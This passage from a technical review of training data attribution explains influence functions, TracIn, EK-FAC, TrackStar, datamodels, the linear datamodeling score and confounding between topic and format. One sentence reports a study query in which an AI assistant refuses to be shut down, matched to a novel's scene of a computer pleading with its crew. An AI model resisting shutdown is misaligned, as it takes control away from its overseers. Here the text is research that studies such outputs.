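Since there are usually far fewer queries than documents, it saves computation to calculate H⁻¹q once for each query and then take its dot product with every document's gradient. Koh and Liang estimated H⁻¹q by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessian, which avoids forming the full matrix but may take thousands of iterations. Most of the computation then goes into the document gradients. According to Grosse and colleagues, computing these for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining did, which is still far less than one training run per document.

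#### Gradient similarity and TracIn

Gradient similarity, the simplest score, is the dot product of the query gradient and the document gradient. It omits the Hessian, so almost all of the computation goes into the gradients, but the omission can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the curvature of the training loss is 1 for the first and 100 for the second. The query gradient is (1, 1), document A's gradient is (1, 0) and document B's is (0, 10). Gradient similarity gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 10. Dividing by the curvature leaves A's score at 1 and reduces B's to 0.1.

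Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. It uses the whole training run to compute influence, instead of only the final model. In the ideal version, each training step uses one example, and that example is credited with the drop in query loss during the step. If the loss falls from 5 to 2 over the run, the credits add up to exactly 3.

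Doing this exactly would require knowing the queries before training and measuring their loss at every step, so Pruthi and colleagues approximate the fall in loss by the step size multiplied by the dot product of the two gradients. They also use a few checkpoints, or copies of the parameters saved during training, instead of the full run. The method requires one gradient per document per checkpoint. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that people often use only the last checkpoint to save money. This reduces the method to gradient similarity.

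Checkpoints lose some detail about the training run, but this isn't always a disadvantage. If training reaches two identical examples at different times, the ideal version gives them different scores, while the checkpoint version gives them the same score. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) argues that the shared score is closer to their expected influence over many random training orders.

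TracIn doesn't account for how later steps change the effect of earlier ones. In the run from 0 to 3, a unit of extra weight on 10 pushes the estimate up by 5 in the first step and by 4 in the second, so its TracIn score would be 9. But the second step also moves the estimate halfway towards the mean, which undoes half of the first push, so the final estimate rises by only 6.5 per unit of weight.

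Pruthi and colleagues prefer TracIn to leave-one-out effects when the data contain near copies, because TracIn gives credit to each copy. A large TracIn score for a document is therefore no evidence that deleting that document would make a difference.

#### EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues kept the curvature and applied the repaired formula to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which makes G manageable by assuming that much of it has a simple structure.

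First, it treats the layers as independent of each other, so that G breaks up into one block per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block still has a trillion entries. But the gradient for each weight is the input to that weight times the gradient at its output. If the inputs and the output gradients are statistically independent, one matrix for the inputs and one for the output gradients, with a million entries each, are enough to reconstruct the block. Both are easy to invert. The "eigenvalue correction" then keeps the matrices' directions but measures the curvature along each direction from actual gradients, which takes another million numbers.

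This calculation leaves out all interactions between layers and some of those within a layer. Grosse and colleagues also included only the multilayer perceptron parts of the network, which hold most of the parameters. They treated the attention parameters, through which tokens affect one another, as fixed. Fitting the curvature takes a lot of compute, but they had to do it only once per model.

They did not have enough compute to calculate gradients for the whole corpus. For some queries, they first used keyword matching to pick 10,000 candidate sequences, which biases the search against text that is related in meaning but not in vocabulary. For others, they searched a larger, unfiltered sample and compressed the query gradients so that they could process hundreds of queries in one pass through the sample. In both cases, they expected to have missed some sequences more influential than the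 ones they found.

#### TrackStar and TRAK

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed TrackStar to search an entire corpus. They applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and 365 million training texts. For each text, TrackStar does the following:

1. It computes the loss gradient for all parameters except the token embeddings.
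2. It divides each component by that component's typical size, which the optimizer has already recorded during training. This is a crude curvature correction that treats every parameter separately.
3. It multiplies the result by a random matrix that shrinks it to 65,536 numbers.
4. It applies a second curvature correction, estimated from both training and query gradients. Including the queries reduces the weight of whatever they all share, such as the wording of a question template.
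5. It divides the vector by its own length.

The score is the dot product of the vectors for the query and the training text. Chang and colleagues compute each text's gradient only once, then save a shrunken version that they can reuse for any later query. The saved index for their corpus contains about 24 trillion numbers.

Random projection adds some noise, but the last step, normalisation, changes the meaning of the score. In the example of the five numbers, the formula gives 1 three times as much influence on the mean as 3, because 1 is three times as far from 4. After normalisation, both have a score of −1. A normalised score measures how well a document's push aligns with the query, regardless of the push's size, so multiplying it by −1/n no longer predicts the effect of removing the document, and one can't add up the scores of a group. Normalisation is meant to keep texts with unusually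 large gradients from dominating every list, and Dai and colleagues use a version of it with EK-FAC for the same reason.

*TRAK* also uses random projection and a curvature matrix built from the projected gradients, but it omits the optimizer correction and the division by length. It usually measures behaviour by the margin between the right answer and the alternatives. It treats the network as a linear model, with each example's gradient as its features, and computes influence in that model, so its accuracy depends on whether the network behaves approximately linearly near its trained parameters. Chang and colleagues mention another drawback, which is that TRAK corrects the gradients only after projection, when it can no longer adjust individual parameters.

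#### Datamodels and unrolling

A datamodel replaces gradients with retraining. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record the behaviour measure for each, and fit a linear regression that predicts the measure from which examples were present. An example's coefficient estimates how much its presence adds to the measure on average. Changing the training subset is a real intervention, so by the definitions used here a datamodel estimates removal effects and isn't an influence score. Chang and colleagues rule out datamodels for language-model pretraining because even one run is expensive.

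The coefficients also depend on what fraction of the data the subsets keep. In the A/B corpus, 50 documents of either type are enough for the skill. If every document has a 50% chance of inclusion, a given document determines whether the model has the skill in about 3.7% of subsets, so its coefficient is about 0.037. If the chance is 90%, nearly every subset has far more than 50 documents of both types, and all the coefficients are practically zero. At any inclusion rate, a linear regression cannot express the rule that one type substitutes for the other.

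Unrolled methods differentiate through the training run itself. Each set of parameters is a function of the previous set and the current batch, so the chain rule can trace the effect of an example's weight from the step that used it through every later step. For the two-step run on the five numbers, this gives the correct 6.5 instead of TracIn's 9. These methods don't require the run to have reached a minimum.

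SOURCE, which Bae and others proposed in 2024, reduces the computation by dividing the training run into a few segments and treating the curvature and average gradients as constant within each. MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), avoids that simplification by differentiating through the actual training steps, so the run must be exactly reproducible. The calculation works backwards from one behaviour measure and must be repeated for each new query. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) say both methods may match leave-one-out effects more closely, but they left them out of their comparison because they scale poorly to many queries. An exact derivative through training is still a slope at full weight, so it would be zero for every document in the A/B corpus.

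### Whether the scores are correlational

Influence scores computed from a single model are designed to estimate causal effects, not correlations. A correlation summarises how two quantities vary together across cases, whereas the influence formula is derived by working out what would happen to a model if someone changed its data. The 6 in the example of the mean is the true rate at which extra weight on 10 raises the mean. An engineer who calculates how far a bridge will sag under a load it has never carried is also making a causal prediction without an experiment. Li and colleagues can state an intervention and a training process for every estimator they discuss, which would make no sense if the scores only summarised associations.

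The word is a much fairer description of what researchers actually do. They compare gradients in one trained model and never change the data. The calculation doesn't use the fact that a document was in the corpus. Pruthi and colleagues point out that researchers can validly score an example from outside the training set, as long as they remember that it had no effect on training. A web page written after a model was finished could therefore rank first for one of the model's skills. A high score is evidence about how the model would respond to more such text, but concluding that the text produced the skill requires a further argument.

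Normalised scores look more literally like correlations. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is a correlation coefficient calculated without first subtracting the means. Two gradients can align because of any feature that the texts share. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a document may score highly for a query about one property because it shares another feature that occurs alongside that property.

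However, their warning would apply even to perfect leave-one-out effects. If removing a page of quiz questions about manners lowers a model's score on social reasoning, the page has a causal effect, but that effect could come from the content about manners or from the quiz format. Calling influence scores "correlational" blurs two separate questions: whether a score correctly predicts a document's effect, and which feature of the document is responsible for it.

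An influence score is a model-based estimate of a causal sensitivity. It yields a prediction that retraining can refute, so it is more than a correlation. But its causal content comes from the assumptions of the derivation, not from an experiment, so it is not causal evidence without qualification. Dai and colleagues treat their scores accordingly. They interpret them as the response of a trained model's grammatical preferences to extra weight on a sentence, and they deleted the top-ranked sentences and retrained before claiming that those sentences had mattered for learning.

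## Testing whether the scores predict what retraining does

Researchers can check influence scores by retraining a small model a few dozen times. They usually summarise the result with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which they calculate as follows:

1. Choose several random subsets of the training data, each containing perhaps 1% of the documents.
2. Add up the influence scores in each subset to predict how deleting it would change the behaviour measure.
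3. Delete each subset in turn, train on the remaining data, and measure the actual change.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted change and again by measured change, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

An LDS of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. With M subsets and no ties, the LDS is 1 − 6Σd²/(M(M² − 1)), where d is the difference between a subset's two ranks. If there are several queries, researchers calculate an LDS for each and report the mean or median.

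### An LDS worked by hand

The model that learned the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is easy to retrain by hand. Its estimate starts at 4, and under the influence formula, deleting a number z should shift it by (4 − z)/5. The predicted change in loss is the total shift times the query gradient, which is 2 for a test value of 2 and 1 for a test value of 3.

| Numbers deleted | Loss on 2, predicted change | Loss on 2, measured change | Loss on 3, predicted change | Loss on 3, measured change |
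|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 10 | −2.40 | −2.00 | −1.20 | 0.00 |
| 3 and 10 | −2.00 | −1.94 | −1.00 | −0.28 |
| 2 and 10 | −1.60 | −1.78 | −0.80 | −0.44 |
| 1 and 10 | −1.20 | −1.50 | −0.60 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.00 | 4.72 | 1.00 | 3.06 |

For the test value of 2, the predicted and measured changes rank the five deletions the same way, so the LDS is 1. But the predicted change for deleting 1 and 2 is less than half the measured change. The LDS doesn't reflect such errors because it depends only on the rankings.

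For the test value of 3, the predicted ranks from top to bottom are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the measured ranks are 4, 3, 2, 1, 5. The squared differences add up to 20, so the LDS is 1 − (6 × 20)/(5 × 24) = 0. The scores are exact derivatives here too, but deleting two of the five numbers is a large change. Deleting 4 and 10 moves the mean from 4 to 2, past the test value, so the loss falls and then returns to its starting value.

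The LDS also depends on the choice of subsets. These five deletions are half of the ten possible pairs, and over all ten pairs the LDS for the test value of 3 is 0.88. An LDS based on a handful of subsets is therefore a rough estimate.

A high LDS is good evidence that the scores can rank other random deletions of about the same size, under the same training procedure, but much weaker evidence about deleting a whole kind of data. A random 1% deletion removes about 1% of every kind of text, so every retrained model is still trained on every kind. In the A/B corpus, where 50 documents of either type are enough for the skill, deleting two relevant documents at random always leaves at least 98 of each type. Scores could perfectly predict the small changes in loss from such deletions and still fail to predict that deleting both types destroys the skill.

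### Arithmetic under controlled conditions

Lee and colleagues ran both kinds of test, small random deletions and the deletion of whole kinds of data, on models that were learning arithmetic. Their models had 86 million and 152 million parameters. Half of the training tokens were web text, and the other half came in equal amounts from four families of synthetic arithmetic. Suppose a problem starts with 17, multiplies it by 2 and adds 6:

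- *Worked examples* state the problem in a fixed notation and then write out the results, 34 and 40.
- *Verbal procedures* describe the same steps in English sentences.
- *Code traces* write the steps as lines of a program, with the result of each line beside it.
- *Primitive facts* apply the two operations to unrelated numbers, as in 88 × 2 = 176 and 412 + 6 = 418, so the result of one never feeds into the other.

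The test used the 200 problems in the withheld order, addition followed by multiplication. Lee and colleagues computed the scores with MAGIC, which differentiates through the actual training steps, and measured behaviour by the loss on the answers.

MAGIC failed over a full training run of the smaller model. The derivative it carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which multiplies it by more than 10⁵⁰ over 30,518 steps. About 45% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Capping the derivative's size made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 with one random seed and 0.168 with another. Each LDS came from only 12 subsets, so it would have had to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The test therefore provided no evidence that the full-run scores predict what retraining does, but it could have missed a moderate correlation.

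Scores for short windows of training predicted the results of retraining much better. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the larger model, which solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the 200 problems. From each checkpoint, they trained for 100 more steps on 25,600 new blocks of text and scored only those blocks. They repeated each window 48 times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the blocks. The median LDS was 0.99 in three of the windows and 0.86 in the one that started from the checkpoint that solved 17 problems.

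The LDS fell as the windows got longer. In the smaller model, with 256 blocks per step, it was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) analyzes related methods, though not MAGIC itself. It also identifies the length of training as one of two factors that govern the approximation error, along with the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

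The high LDS values describe very small effects. In the first window, deleting 1% of the blocks typically changed the loss by 0.08%. Within the windows, accuracy changed by a few problems at most. The validated scores therefore explain small differences in how fast the loss fell, but the jump in accuracy happened over a longer period.

Lee and colleagues also tested plain gradient similarity on six windows, using the same retrained models. Its LDS ranged from −0.08 to 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC. But its rankings looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful, so someone who read only the top-ranked blocks would probably have trusted the rankings.

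#### What carries over to another run

The near-zero correlations between block rankings from different runs are compatible with an LDS of 0.99. Each retraining check started from the same checkpoint and used the same data order as the scored run, so it shared everything peculiar to that run. Even within a single window, the rankings for the eight test problems correlated only weakly with each other (0.08 to 0.42), so no single list of blocks accounted for the skill in one run of one model.

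Worked examples and primitive facts were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When the skill was first appearing, they were 2.6 and 2.1 times as common in the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and 2.4 and 2.2 times as common in the most harmful 5%. Web text was rare in both groups. Each family's average score was small and changed sign between windows. A researcher could therefore conclude that worked examples teach arithmetic or that they hinder it, depending on which group of blocks they looked at. The scores do show that the loss was unusually sensitive to these two families.

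#### Deleting a whole family

To find out how much the model needed each family, Lee and colleagues went back to the checkpoint that solved 17 problems. They deleted 3,200 of the next 25,600 blocks and trained on the rest for eight passes. For comparison, they deleted 3,200 blocks at random instead. They ran each version with three seeds.

| Deleted blocks | Problems solved in each run, of 200 | Mean |
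|---|---|---|
| All worked examples | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| All primitive facts | 119, 126, 133 | 126 |
| All code traces | 137, 139, 141 | 139 |
| All verbal procedures | 142, 143, 146 | 143.7 |
| Random blocks | 143, 146, 155 | 148 |
| A quarter of the web text | 161, 163, 165 | 163 |

Without worked examples, the model never learned to solve the problems and could no longer solve the 17 it had solved before. Worked examples were therefore necessary in this continuation of training, although their average influence was close to zero. They were the only family in the test's format, so deleting them removed practice in that format along with the arithmetic.

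The other differences are harder to interpret because random deletion kept arithmetic at 50% of the data, while deleting any one arithmetic family reduced it to 43%. The gain from deleting web text is equally hard to interpret because that deletion raised the arithmetic share to 57%. The arithmetic deletions are easier to compare with each other, and models retrained without primitive facts solved 13 to 18 fewer problems than those retrained without code traces or verbal procedures.

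Ranking the four families by how common they were among the helpful blocks gave the same order as ranking them by how many problems the model could no longer solve after each was deleted. That is encouraging, but with four families a perfect match would happen by chance once in 24 times. The ranking also could not have predicted that the model would lose 22 problems after one deletion and all 148 after another. These runs all started from a partly trained model, so they do not show what a model trained from scratch without worked examples would learn.

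### Training randomness

Some of the disagreement between influence scores and retraining results comes from noise in the retraining. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, reported that influence functions often failed to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining in deep networks. Bae and colleagues replied that the functions accurately estimate a different quantity. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, added that leave-one-out retraining is too noisy for a fair comparison.

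Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. Deleting a document changes the distribution slightly, and an attribution method should predict that change, not the outcome of a particular run. Suppose that accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and deleting a document lowers the average by 0.01 points. To estimate that effect with a standard error of 0.005 points, a researcher would need 80,000 runs with the document and 80,000 without it. The difference between two single runs would be almost entirely random variation. Using many runs of small networks, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that common methods could closely approximate the distribution of models trained with one example left out.

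They also proved that influence functions are the long-run limit of unrolled differentiation, apart from movement in directions where the loss is flat. The proof doesn't require a unique best solution, which removes a standard objection to the formula. It assumes that training settles at a minimum with steadily shrinking steps, but language model training usually stops before then. The experiments used small tables of data and handwritten digits, so this reply weakens the old negative result but doesn't show that the scores work for pretraining.

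The distribution can also change in ways an average does not capture. In a small regression task, deleting one training point moved the average prediction the most, while deleting a different point changed the distribution the most, mainly by making the predictions much more variable. The ordinary LDS compares only average effects, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions that compare whole distributions. The difference matters when a capability is defined by a threshold. Suppose models average 80% on a test and the capability requires 75%. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, practically every model has the capability. If deleting some documents raises the standard deviation to 5 points, about one model in six lacks it, although the average is the same.

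### Groups of documents

A sum of individual scores also leaves out how the documents in a group interact. Koh, Ang and others (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that such sums correlated well with the measured effects of removing groups from several real datasets, even when the sums were far from the actual size of those effects. They also showed that this correlation doesn't hold in general. Hu and others (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that choosing the examples with the highest individual scores can miss the most influential group, even in linear regression. Recomputing the scores after each choice partly solved this problem.

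Summing the scores of similar documents tends to overestimate the effect of adding them all, because a model learns less from the second document than from the first. But it tends to underestimate the effect of deleting them all, because each score is calculated with the other documents still in the training data. To claim that documents are necessary is to claim something about deleting them, so summed scores will tend to understate how much a model depends on a large group of similar pages.

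*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction for the curvature of the behaviour measure. The correction is ½Δ · KΔ, where Δ is the predicted shift in the parameters from the deletion and K is the matrix of second derivatives of the behaviour measure. It includes a term for every pair of documents, which is positive when the two push the model in similar directions.

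In the example of the mean, suppose 4 and 10 are deleted and the test value is 3. The predicted shift in the mean is −1.2 and the curvature is 1, so the correction adds 0.72 and raises the predicted change in loss from −1.2 to −0.48. The measured change was 0. The remaining error arises because the mean actually shifted by −2, and the correction doesn't improve the predicted shift.

Heo and colleagues tested the correction on six combinations of datasets and small models, using groups of similar examples to make the test difficult. The correction gave the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six and raised the correlation by as much as 0.67. The plain sums had a correlation near zero for some of the harder combinations. Nobody has yet shown that the correction predicts the effect of deleting a whole kind of text from a pretraining corpus.

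### Benchmarks and disagreement between methods

Retraining a language model takes so much compute that researchers often test attribution methods on other tasks, such as finding the documents that state a fact. These tests have produced conflicting results. Zhe Li and others (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests and that comparing the model's internal representations worked better. No method was best at every task in DATE-LM, a benchmark by Jiao and others that covers data selection, filtering and fact tracing. BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, did better than gradient methods in Chang and colleagues' fact-tracing tests but worse in DATE-LM.

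Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that these benchmarks differ in several ways, so it is unclear what causes the conflict. They built a benchmark in which they could change one property at a time. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value, so that the model could have learned each fact only from their documents. Then they measured what share of a fact's documents a method ranked at the top.

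Increasing the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 lowered that share from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout because the invented names made the right documents easy to find. Comparing internal representations worked poorly in every test, contrary to what the 2024 result would suggest.

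Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two choices. Most methods average over all the tokens in a document, although only a few tokens state the fact. The usual loss also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. Its gradient equals 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct token, so at p = 0.99 it is only a hundredth as large. In one test with irrelevant documents added, using the log-odds and keeping each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share found by plain gradient similarity from 0.01 to 1.00.

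A method can find the right documents without predicting the effect of deleting them, so Yu and colleagues also deleted the top-ranked documents in an existing fact-tracing dataset and retrained. When they deleted the most documents, switching to the log-odds increased the drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and making both changes increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. So if deleting top-ranked documents has little effect, the ranking may be bad, and the model may still depend heavily on documents the method missed.

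Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared attribution methods with each other in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets and used 12 methods to rank 1,000 training documents for each of the 35 resulting models. The methods used gradients, internal representations, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Rankings based on different kinds of information agreed poorly, and gradient and embedding rankings were almost uncorrelated.

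Even plain gradient similarity and the full influence function had negligible rank correlation on average. Yet Schoenegger and Roth found that scores from one could often predict which of two documents the other would rank higher. They interpret this to mean that the methods agree on individual comparisons but disagree on the full ranking. A more likely explanation is that the two rankings are similar for some queries and nearly reversed for others. The test fits a separate weight for each query, and this weight can be negative, so a reversed ranking can predict the order as well as a matching one.

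The study has no retraining results, so it cannot show which methods are better. But it does show how much freedom a researcher has, and Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A report that names one kind of web page as the source of a skill is more convincing if its authors chose the method before seeing the rankings, or if a method based on different information gives the same result.

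### Judging scores by their use

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that attribution should be judged by whether it helps developers choose pretraining data. A ranking of documents is specific to the run that produced it, but a property that explains the ranking, such as a way of structuring explanations, might help in other runs. They propose turning such properties into rules for selecting data and testing the rules on new corpora against methods that need less computation. Both approaches should have the same total computing budget, including the computation used to find the rule. They say their position fails if the rules derived from attribution don't do better.

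This is a sensible test for a developer, but it can't show where an existing skill came from. Documents that taught a skill may be of little use once the model has learned it, and a filter that needs little compute could select better data without identifying the source of any skill. Matlin and colleagues accept this distinction and require different evidence for claims about past contribution and claims about future value.

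Plain influence scores have a mixed record. Heo and colleagues used several methods to select 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model. When fine-tuned on the examples with the highest individual influence, the model averaged 57.3 across seven tasks, compared with 63.0 after random selection. On one set of school mathematics problems, it scored 19%, compared with 47% after random selection. Selecting with the interaction correction, which avoids picking many similar examples, raised the average to 66.9.

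Matlin and colleagues also discuss an attempt by Coalson and others to reduce toxic output from a 160-million-parameter model. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest EK-FAC scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of the corpus reduced it by 33% but made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text. Coalson and others then scored individual tokens, subtracted their influence on non-toxic text, and penalised the model for learning the small clusters of tokens that remained. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level, with little loss of fluency. Penalising the same tokens also reduced toxicity in models of up to a billion parameters trained on the same corpus. It is still unknown whether a low-compute toxicity classifier could have found equally good tokens with the same total compute.

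## Telling topic, format and wording apart in the top-ranked documents

An influence score can correctly predict a document's effect on a model without showing which feature of the document is responsible. Researchers usually look for that feature by reading the top-ranked documents and describing what they share with the query. But a web page can share many features with a query, such as topic, format and wording, and a reader can easily pick the most interesting one and overlook the rest.

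### What researchers found when they read the lists

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues were the first to do this for large language models. They compared four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and searched at least 10 million training sequences of 512 tokens each. In one query, an AI assistant solves a school problem about Natalia, who sells clips to her friends. For the smallest model, the influential sequence they show comes from a lawsuit about the clips that secure an elevator car. For the largest, it works out the average number of friends in a group of four girls. In another query, an assistant refuses to be shut down. The smallest model's top 20 sequences all shared short strings with the query, such as "continue" and "existing". The largest model's included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay.

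Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models generalise more abstractly, but the examples they printed were selected. For the clips problem, they skipped five of the smallest model's sequences that only repeated words, and they printed the largest model's second-ranked sequence instead of its first. They also set aside sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, although they didn't know whether these were errors or real effects. The examples suggest that the top of a ranking depends on the model as well as the skill, but they can't show how common each kind of match is.

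Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, counted the matches. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) sampled from throughout pretraining. For each model, they used 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. Both models calculated the slopes of lines, the smaller one also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one also solved linear equations. They measured behaviour by the log-probability of the model's whole response, including the steps it wrote out.

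Among the 500 highest-ranked documents, Ruis and colleagues found the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they found answers only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. When they searched a random part of the sample, they found the results of individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500, so the arithmetic answers weren't simply missing from the sample. They found only three such results for slopes and linear equations, so the lack of answers at the top of those rankings is weaker evidence.

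Text that showed how to do the problem did rank highly. For 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one, the top 100 documents included code or formulas for calculating a slope. A document's score for one slope question also predicted its score for another, while the scores for most pairs of factual questions were unrelated. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models learn procedures from many documents and apply them, instead of retrieving answers.

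Questions about slopes share wording and answer layout as well as a procedure. To check whether these similarities explained the correlation, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and most of the correlation disappeared. This is good evidence that the wording of the questions wasn't responsible, but weaker evidence about the layout of the answers, because the model probably doesn't write out steps for a question that needs no reasoning. They acknowledge that the formatting of the steps seems to account for some of the correlation. In their retraining check, removing high-scoring documents lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, but those documents came from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model, not pretraining data.

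The passages that most influence a model's answer to a factual question often don't state the fact. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar and other methods to rank all the passages in their model's training corpus for each of 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. To test each ranking, they used another model to check whether any of the top ten passages stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each of those passages and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

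| Ranking method | Facts stated in the top ten | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Text embeddings | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Gradient similarity without normalisation | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Gradient similarity with normalisation | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer two and a half times as much. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

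The one-step test gives gradient methods an advantage. TrackStar retrieves passages whose gradients align with the query's, and a training step moves the model along the passage's gradient, so the test measures nearly what the method computes. The test also trains an already finished model on each passage, so it can't show which text the model originally learned the answer from.

Chang and colleagues also sorted the top passages by type. For facts whose two names appear together between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus, close to 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about another Alemayehu, a professor in California. Such a passage could help the model associate the name with Ethiopia, which would be enough for a good guess.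 For the Munich Symphony Orchestra's home country, the top passage was a recording credit for an orchestra from Amsterdam. A few passages had no visible connection to the query. The top result for the city where Cadillac was founded, for instance, was an announcement for a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia.

### Features that occur together

The general problem is confounding. In the diagram below, each arrow means "affects".

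```
                +--> topic --------+
                |                  |
                +--> format -------+
                |                  |
kind of source -+--> length -------+--> document gradient --> influence score
                |                  |                                 ^
                +--> vocabulary ---+                                 |
                |                  |                          query gradient
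                +--> answer style -+
```

A document's source affects all five features, so they tend to occur together. A quiz site has short pages, lettered options and brief answers, while a newspaper has long articles in continuous prose. All five features also affect the gradient, because a document's gradient is the sum of the gradients for its tokens. On a quiz page about manners, some tokens' gradients depend on how well the model predicts polite behaviour, and others on how well it predicts a letter after the word "Answer". If the query is a multiple-choice question, its gradient also depends on how well the model predicts such a letter, so a quiz about geology can score highly for a question about manners.

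The topics of the top-ranked documents can be misleading when topic and format are correlated. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages, and 100 of them are about manners. Of these, 80 are quizzes and 20 are articles. Of the other 900 pages, 90 are quizzes and 810 are articles. Suppose every quiz has a score of 1 and every article has a score of 0, so topic makes no difference to the score. The average score is still 0.8 for pages about manners and 0.1 for the rest. Someone who reads the 170 top-ranked pages will find that 47% of them are about manners, compared with 10% of the corpus, and will probably conclude that the skill comes from text about manners.

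An influence score applies to a whole document. Concluding that a document scored highly because it is about manners requires comparing documents that differ in topic but share a format. In the example, quizzes about manners score the same as quizzes about other subjects, so the topic does not explain the high score. Researchers can make this comparison in a real corpus by sorting its pages by both topic and format, as Matlin and colleagues did for Olmo 3.

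Real corpora are harder to analyse than the example for two reasons. First, topic affects vocabulary directly, since a page about manners has to use words about manners. Comparing only pages with identical vocabulary therefore removes part of the effect of topic along with the confounding. Second, features can work together. If only quizzes about manners had a score of 1, changing either the topic or the format would remove the effect, so it would be wrong to credit either one alone.

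### A test in which researchers knew what to look for

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence methods find documents with a particular property when the researchers already know which documents have it. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had the property. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which was some evidence that the first model had relied on the removed sentences for those items. Then they measured precision at 10, the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the property.

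They trained small models of the GPT-2 type on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical patterns:

- which quantifiers can follow "there", as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars"
- agreement of reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself"
- words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation
- the order of words in questions such as "Which girls ran?"

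Sindlinger and colleagues used an automatic parser to find and remove sentences with each pattern. In the models trained on the most text, this lowered accuracy on the negation pattern from 86% to 54% and on the question pattern from 58.7% to 44.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Only the quantifier pattern stayed above chance in models trained on 1.3 billion tokens or more. They suspect that their filter missed some examples and that this pattern is easy to learn.

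The influence methods had mixed success. Precision at 10 was as high as 86% for quantifiers, but at most 51% for the negation and question patterns and 30% for reflexives. For facts, it was at most 35% for the model trained on general text and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. These figures are still far above chance. If a fact had 500 matching sentences in a pool of 5 million, ten sentences chosen at random would have a precision of about 0.01% on average.

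The quantifier pattern had the highest precision even though filtering affected it least in the larger models, so precision is a poor guide to how much a model depends on a particular kind of sentence.

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant, and counting only exact matches would wrongly dismiss them as noise. For "The boy hurt himself", a supporting sentence might be "The boy hurt his knee", which also links a pronoun to "boy". For the negation pattern, some sentences contained a negation without the special word, or the word without a negation. Even among the retrieved sentences with the full pattern, about 30% had a different word from the one in the query.

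#### Facts and the sentences that state them

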